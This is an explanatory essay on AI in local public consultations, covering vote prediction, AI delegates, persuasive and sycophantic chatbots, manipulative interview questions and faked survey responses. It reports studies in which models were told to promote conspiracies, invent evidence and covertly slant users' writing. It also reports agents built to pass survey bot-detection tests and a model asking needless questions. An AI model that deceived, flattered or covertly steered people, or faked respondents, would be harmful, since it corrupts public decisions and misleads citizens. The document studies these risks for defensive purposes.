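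Suppose 100 residents vote on a statement, 60 for and 40 against, and two methods each predict 80 of the votes correctly. The first mistakes 10 supporters for opponents and 10 opponents for supporters, so its predicted total is still 60 to 40. The second mistakes 20 supporters for opponents, so it predicts that the statement loses 40 to 60. The two methods would seem equally good if judged only by accuracy.

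Prediction errors can also cancel out in the total while hiding a division between groups. If one neighbourhood supports a bus lane and opposes a car park, and another wants the reverse, a method might predict 50% support for each project in each neighbourhood. These predictions would pass a common test of fairness because they treat the neighbourhoods equally, but they don't show that the neighbourhoods disagree.

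Lequeu and colleagues compared methods of predicting votes in 14 real consultations by hiding some of the votes and checking the predictions against them. The methods ranged from copying the votes of similar participants to asking a language model. Accuracy explained only 5 to 14% of the variation in three measures of how far each method distorted the overall picture. The most accurate method came fifth on two of these measures and sixth on the other. In the consultations that recorded demographic facts, even the least distorting method misjudged support for the average statement by about 22 percentage points in the group where it did worst. Part of that error may be noise, because small groups have few votes to check against.

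Giving the model more of each person's votes improved its accuracy and reduced its errors about groups, but did little to improve its estimates of the statements' overall approval rates. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that prediction can supplement a broad consultation but cannot replace one. A council that uses prediction should at least publish the votes people cast separately from the votes a model predicted.

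### When asking can stop

A council can sometimes leave people out without guessing what they want. Given the answers so far, an option is a *possible winner* if at least one way of filling in the missing answers would make it win or tie for first place. It is a *necessary winner* if every way would, which means that further answers cannot defeat it.

Suppose ten residents each name their favourite project, and the one with the most votes wins. The council asks them one at a time.

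| Residents asked | Pool | Library | Bus | Still to ask | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All three |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | All three |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Bus only |

After seven answers, the bus has 4 votes, the library could still reach 5, and the pool could still reach 4. The eighth resident chooses the bus, which brings it to 5, and the library can then reach at most 4 and the pool 3. The bus is a necessary winner, so the council would build the same project whether or not it asked the last two people.

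Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, point out that the winner can't be certain until at least half the voters have answered, because until then the remaining voters could all favour another option and make it win. Asking everybody for their favourite therefore takes at most twice as many questions as the minimum, and no method that chooses questions without knowing the answers in advance can guarantee a better ratio.

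More questions can be skipped when a rule uses full rankings, because people can stop partway down their lists. With three projects, for example, the *Borda count* gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. If six of the ten residents put the bus first and four put the library first, the bus is certain of at least 12 points. The pool cannot win, because it would get only 10 points even if everyone ranked it second. The library could still reach 14, so the remaining questions only need to determine whether the bus or the library wins.

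Shah and Yu turn this into a general method. It asks everyone for their next favourite, calculates the lowest and highest score each option could end up with, and drops any option whose highest score is below another's lowest. It then stops questioning anyone who has ranked all the remaining options. On more than 7,000 sets of real rankings, it typically asked about twice as many questions as would have been enough in hindsight. But the worst-case waste of any questioning method grows in proportion to the number of options under the Schulze method and every other voting rule that always elects an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one.

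If the council stops early, it learns which option wins but not the margin, because the two residents it skipped might both have chosen the library. It could also miss relevant information, since one of them might have known that the bus route crosses a weak bridge.

### Knowing whether the answer is already there

When a delegate doesn't know something about its user, it has to decide whether to ask. Suppose Dee has never said whether she prefers the pool or the library. Her delegate should ask if the answer would change the result, but it doesn't need to if the bus wins either way. If the council can't afford any of the three projects, asking about preferences won't help, and somebody has to change the budget or the plans.

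In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 4,320 problems of these three kinds, such as scheduling a meeting or choosing a flat for a group. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra chose the right kind of response 92.57% of the time. Of its 321 failures, 303 came on problems where it already had enough information to act. A delegate like this would seldom overrule a user by guessing, but it would ask needless questions. The model was also tested on a separate set of paired problems, where only one problem in each pair called for a question or a change of plan. Clearer instructions about what the answer had to contain raised the share of pairs it got right from 76.67% to 98.33%.

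*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) found the opposite fault in older models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If Ann ranks the pool first, the library second and the bus third, her ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have the pool alone or the library and the bus together. All four models nearly always chose the set with the single best item, even when the other set had 20 items, and seldom said they were assuming anything. The two studies used different problems, so they can't show that newer models have swapped one fault for the other. The silent assumption is more dangerous for a council, because a resident will notice an unnecessary question but won't notice that a necessary one was left out.

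### The case for delegates

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a survey of near-term tools by the research organisation Forethought, argues that groups miss many good agreements because negotiators have too little time and withhold too much information. It proposes that each person openly tell an AI delegate what they want. The delegates then bargain through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive private information without passing it on, and return with an offer and an explanation of the trade-offs. If a delegate can't confidently predict what its user would think about something important, it asks them.

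Ann, for example, might settle for a bus to the next town's pool, but she won't say so in public while a pool in her own town could still win. If her delegate could tell the mediator this in confidence, the town might find a compromise that it would miss in an open meeting.

Delegates could also help people who have no time for meetings or online discussions, such as Dee, who may otherwise have nobody to speak for her.

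Forethought describes several obstacles. Developers don't yet know how to make a delegate reliably serve a person's real interests instead of pleasing her in the short term, and today's systems are not secure enough for high-stakes bargaining. People will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. Companies could use confidential deals to fix prices, and richer users may be able to afford more capable delegates. Forethought suggests starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office.

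### The evening Joan doesn't spend

Low and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own project. People are supposed to deliberate partly because it changes what they want, but on their site the delegates do most of the deliberating. A delegate with a memory of Joan's first questionnaire would go on competently supporting the library on her behalf, and she would never spend the evening with the plans that led her to prefer the bus line. She might change her mind after reading the winning statement, but the site has no way to determine whether the statement was the reason.

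It is also unclear who answers for a delegate's mistakes. Residents can question a councillor and vote her out. If Joan's delegate misstates her view, the fault might lie with the company that runs the site, the developer of the model or Joan herself, who didn't open the weekly email. Low and colleagues warn that such errors could distort decisions while participation appears broad. As a precaution, the council could treat a delegate's vote as provisional until the resident confirms it, and report confirmed and unconfirmed votes separately. If different projects won in the two counts, the council would know it had to ask people directly.

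### An agent for each person

Even delegates that know their users well may serve them badly as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, patients booking urgent appointments at a full clinic, programmers waiting to merge their code, and groups ordering food or booking a trip. The separate agents did worse in every setting, although the size of the gap varied with the model. In the computing-budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%.

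In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The teams' usual problem was timing. Someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but that agent had the message available when it ordered only 47 to 67% of the time. In most runs, at least one agent also made a change that contradicted the request.

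Some of these problems had simple fixes. When the software stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the change. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But each setting needed its own fix, and Paliskara and colleagues note that agents that meet outside experiments may have nobody to provide one.

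These tasks required coordination, and a voting rule like the one Low and colleagues use removes much of the need for delegates to coordinate, so the results apply more directly to Forethought's negotiators. A single agent for the whole town would avoid the confusion, but everyone would have to trust it to weigh their interests fairly.

Delegates built on the same model may also all make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated 50 GPT agents choosing between two roads. Adding one sentence, which warned that others might follow the same routing tip, led most of the agents to take the same road and raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged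 80 minutes and the people's 44, so residents who relied on a delegate would have had longer journeys than those who chose for themselves.

### Helping losers accept a result

Some residents will lose no matter how a council decides. Political scientists call these residents' willingness to accept the result as legitimate *losers' consent*. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence from AI interviews could strengthen it.

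The 181 American participants voted on three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage. About half had earlier given an AI a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, saw a display that placed each interviewee by how strongly a model predicted that person supported the proposal. Clicking on an interviewee opened a short biography and recordings of relevant experiences. All participants then learned that the decision had gone against them.

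Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood the decision better (by 0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to comply with it (by 0.34), though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). Their views on the policies did not measurably change, so the display seems to have made it easier to accept a decision they disagreed with.

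The interview alone made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust. It also weakened the effect of the display, so that the estimated gain in trust from seeing the display was only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 for people who had been interviewed. This is a drawback for a council that hopes to interview everyone. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and so took defeat harder. The comparison also favored the display, because the other participants saw the result with almost no explanation.

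The researchers staged the results. They decided in advance that everyone would lose, and chose which interviewees to show so that the predicted support matched the announced outcome. One participant who had not seen the display complained that the process was "rigged". Another, who had seen it, correctly suspected that the percentages were not real, but was reassured by hearing their own recording among the others, which were all genuine. A display like this can evidently raise trust in a result that doesn't deserve it, so a council that uses one should also publish the actual votes and let an outsider check how it chose the interviewees.

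## AI that shifts or fakes the views being collected

Publishing the actual votes helps only if they express what residents think. AI can interfere while residents are still forming a view, by suggesting words as they write a comment or by arguing with them. It can also submit answers for people who never took part.

### Help with the writing

Many consultations ask people to comment in their own words, and many people now write with software that suggests the next sentence. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest were split into two groups and had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue that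 social media is good for society and the other's to argue that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

Each assistant made people about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side. People still composed 63% of their sentences without the assistant and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. Haste explains only part of the effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants moved the opinions expressed by 0.38 in the quickest posts and by 0.20 in posts that took four to six minutes to write.

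The assistants also affected what people said afterwards. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own opinion, only 30% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

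Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, but a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, did so in the second of its two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with an assistant that favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than unaided writers. Reading a list of the same arguments beforehand had a weaker effect. In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and did the writing task weeks later. Assisted writers moved towards the assistant's side, while unaided writers did not change their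 opinions.

About 30% of the assisted writers in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested text, yet their attitudes shifted too. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, they may have differed from the unaided group to begin with. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so those who refused probably started further from the assistant's position than average. Comparing them with the unaided group therefore probably understates the effect on them.

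About three-quarters of people who wrote with the AI's suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their views. "Nothing helped," senior researcher Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks. The assistants tested were also more slanted than an ordinary product is likely to be.

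*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how AI might shift the views people submit. People who write with AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and build on the ones the AI suggests. If a comment form offers Joan a sentence about parking as soon as she pauses, she may never get as far as remembering that she swims twice a week.

### Nine minutes of argument

A chatbot can go further than an autocomplete tool by answering objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 language models tried to persuade people to agree with a given position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The paper measures persuasion as the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between people who had these conversations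 and a control group that had no such conversation.

Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.6.

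Training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect on some models. The team trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. The Habermas Machine also writes many drafts and uses predictions to choose among them. A similar design could therefore be used to find agreement or to persuade, depending on what the second model is trained to predict.

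The most persuasive models tended to make the most factual claims, and methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told one model to invent evidence, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

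In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than even experts, so people are unlikely to match these systems.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether true conclusions are easier to argue for. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The table shows how belief changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three of their four studies.

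| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, truth had no advantage on average. People even rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. The instruction cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds. The remaining effect came partly from true statements that the model selected or stripped of context to suggest a false conclusion, a tactic Costello and colleagues call *paltering*.

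In the fourth study, researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Belief in the conspiracy rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Corrections straight after the conversation undid the misleading effect in every study that reported one, but the researchers could correct the claims only because they knew the model had misled people.

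All these models were instructed to persuade, so the results show what a dishonest organiser could do but not whether a neutral interviewer would move opinion as far. Li and colleagues detected no average shift caused by their neutral interviewer.

### The agreeable chatbot

A model can also distort people's views by agreeing with them, a tendency called *sycophancy*. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers with help from a chatbot. An unmodified chatbot had the same effect as one told to give examples that confirmed the user's guess. Users' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third.

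A simple calculation shows why even a careful thinker can fall for this. Suppose Bill thinks that 70% of residents would use the bus, his neighbour thinks that only 30% would, and Bill gives each estimate an even chance of being right. He asks a chatbot for examples, and it describes three residents who would use the bus. If he takes them for a random sample, the odds in favour of his estimate become

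(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

and his confidence rises from 50% to about 93%. But if the chatbot was looking for people who agreed with him, it would have found three under either estimate. His confidence should have stayed at 50%.

Sycophancy may also make people less ready to compromise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who received affirming answers were less inclined to repair a conflict with another person than those whose AI did not automatically side with them. The study concerned personal disputes, but residents who arrive at a meeting after an AI has agreed with them could well be harder to bring to a compromise too.

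A chatbot that agrees with people on both sides may leave the average rating unchanged, so organisers would have to check whether each side had become more extreme or more confident.

### Three ways to ask about the hospital

Informing becomes hard to distinguish from influencing when an interviewer asks a follow-up question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Rational persuasion* is open about its aim and offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. *Manipulation* bypasses the person's ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. Given these definitions, *informing* can mean supplying relevant facts without trying to lead the person to a particular conclusion.

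Suppose Joan has just said that she would put the library first. An AI interviewer could respond in three ways:

| Follow-up question | What it does |
|---|---|
| "The bus would stop at the hospital, but it would cost more to run than the library. Does either fact matter to you?" | Informs |
| "My job is to make the case for the bus. It would stop at the hospital. Does that change your mind?" | Persuades openly |
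| "Would you still choose the library if your neighbours went on missing their hospital appointments?" | Leads her, and may manipulate her |

The third question assumes that the bus would solve the problem, and it makes "yes" sound heartless. But if the hospital's records show that patients do miss appointments for lack of a bus, the question raises a true and relevant point, and a good friend might ask it in much the same words. Every follow-up question draws attention to something, so that alone doesn't make a question manipulative.

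A fair interviewer might also ask bus supporters awkward questions, such as "Would you still choose the bus if the children's reading room had to close?" An interviewer that puts awkward questions only to library supporters pushes people towards the bus, even if every question is reasonable on its own. Joan cannot detect this from her own interview, so someone has to compare the questions that different people received.

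Counting manipulative phrases is not enough to show how much a model shifts people's views. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. In each, some participants talked to a model with a hidden aim, such as winning support for a policy. Others talked to a model with the same aim and instructions to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt. A control group read one-sided information cards. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the model was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed more people's views than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of view.

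The milder version was not rational persuasion by Akbulut and colleagues' own definition, because its aim was hidden. They also define manipulation as deliberate, whereas Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model may favour an opinion by accident. An accidental slant may not wrong Joan as manipulation does, but it spoils the council's results just as much. The council therefore has to ask whether a different but equally fair question would have changed her answer, as well as whether anyone meant to mislead her.

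### Respondents who were never there

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that could complete online surveys as if it were a person. In his abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

Estimates of how often this happens vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared non-human, compared with 16% at a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific, which recruits participants for online research, paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the claims because Prolific had not released the tool.

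Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made their own tests and data public in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that real people almost always passed and AI agents often failed. On seven online platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of those tested in person. Prolific had the lowest rate, not significantly different from the in-person rate, and Mechanical Turk again had the highest. Some of those who failed may have been real people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

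Mechanical Turk respondents were much more accepting of using AI to complete surveys than people tested in person were, but the difference was no longer significant after Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses.

An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed them. Each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would do this for money. But in a public consultation, someone might do it to change the result. If 520 real residents want the bus and 480 want the pool, 50 false responses would put the pool ahead. A builder hoping for the pool contract could buy them for about $310.

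A dispute in southern California shows how hard it can be to establish whether public comments were faked and whether AI was used. The region's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments on proposed rules for cleaner heating, most of them through a campaign against the rules. Planning Magazine reports that the agency became suspicious and asked about 175 of the people named as senders whether they had written the comments. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters, according to Government Technology. The head of the firm behind the campaign software told Canary Media that it had not used AI in this case. Five replies are too few to show how many of the comments were false. But checking only that the senders existed would not have exposed the letters sent in those three people's names, because the people were real.

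### What a check costs

The agency is considering a system that would require human verification, which can also keep out real people. Suppose 20 of 2,000 responses are false, and a test catches all 20 but also wrongly fails 2.4% of real residents, the rate Zhang and colleagues found. The test would reject about 48 genuine responses, so seven in ten of the rejected responses would be from real people. The council would need to give them another way to take part.

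Asking for identity documents can also reduce privacy by linking people's names to their opinions. Some people may stay away for that reason, or because they don't have the documents. There is little direct evidence on how many would stay away from a local consultation, but even a modest drop in participation could change the result if some groups stayed away more than others.

Suppose 600 people from the town centre and 400 from Dee's estate would take part without a check. If 35% of the first group and 80% of the second support the bus, it has 530 supporters out of 1,000. If the check deters 10% of people in the centre and 40% on the estate, support falls to 381 out of 780, or 49%, and the bus loses its majority even though nobody has changed their mind or cheated.

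The council could instead post each adult a single-use code and keep no record of who received which one. That would limit each person to one response without attaching names to answers, though it would miss people with no fixed address. Neither a code nor a passport shows who wrote the answer. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants from a panel that checks identities tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. These attempts do not prove that the participants used AI, but they show that checking identities does little to guarantee that people write their own answers.

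### Remedies, tried and untried

Letting participants decide the final wording, as Aoyama's tool does, stops a system from attributing statements to them that they didn't approve, but the system can still influence their opinions. Everyone in the writing experiments controlled the final text, and their attitudes still shifted. Warnings didn't prevent this either. Instructing the system to use only accurate arguments has better experimental support, but a leading question may contain no claim to check.

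None of these experiments tested whether publishing an AI interviewer's instructions protects the people it interviews. Publication would expose a hidden aim like those in Akbulut and colleagues' study, but it would miss some slants, since the model in that study sometimes used manipulative techniques without being told to. Outsiders therefore also need to be able to run the system. They could invent pairs of residents who differ only in which project they support, have the AI interview both, and compare its questions.

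Survey researchers have long randomised the order of questions, but whether this helps in AI interviews is untested. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) lists the number and phrasing of follow-up questions, and the effects of model bias, as open questions. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) finds the quality of AI-written follow-ups unclear. Asking half the residents about the hospital first and the other half about the cost first would show whether the order mattered, just as drawing lots would for Tomas's two programmes. Shuffling can't remove a slant that all the questions share, and it is harder to do when the AI makes up each question in response to the last answer.

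Using several models might help to reveal a slant, but it would not necessarily cancel it out. The four newer models that Costello and colleagues told to promote conspiracies changed belief by an average of

(23.2 + 20.9 + 16.1 − 14.0) / 4 ≈ 11.6 points

so sharing the interviews equally among them would still have misled people. Comparing the models would have been more useful, because the one that moved belief in the opposite direction would have prompted someone to read the transcripts. Costello and colleagues tested each model separately, not as a safeguard, and models that all share the same slant would raise no such alarm.

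Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. A council could similarly ask residents to write a few sentences on its form before the AI suggests anything or interviews them, and keep these with their final answers. It could also give a randomly chosen group the same facts and the same time to think, without the AI. If the interviewed residents moved towards the bus and the others did not, the council would know the interview had caused the shift. It would still have to read the interview questions to judge whether their influence was a fault.
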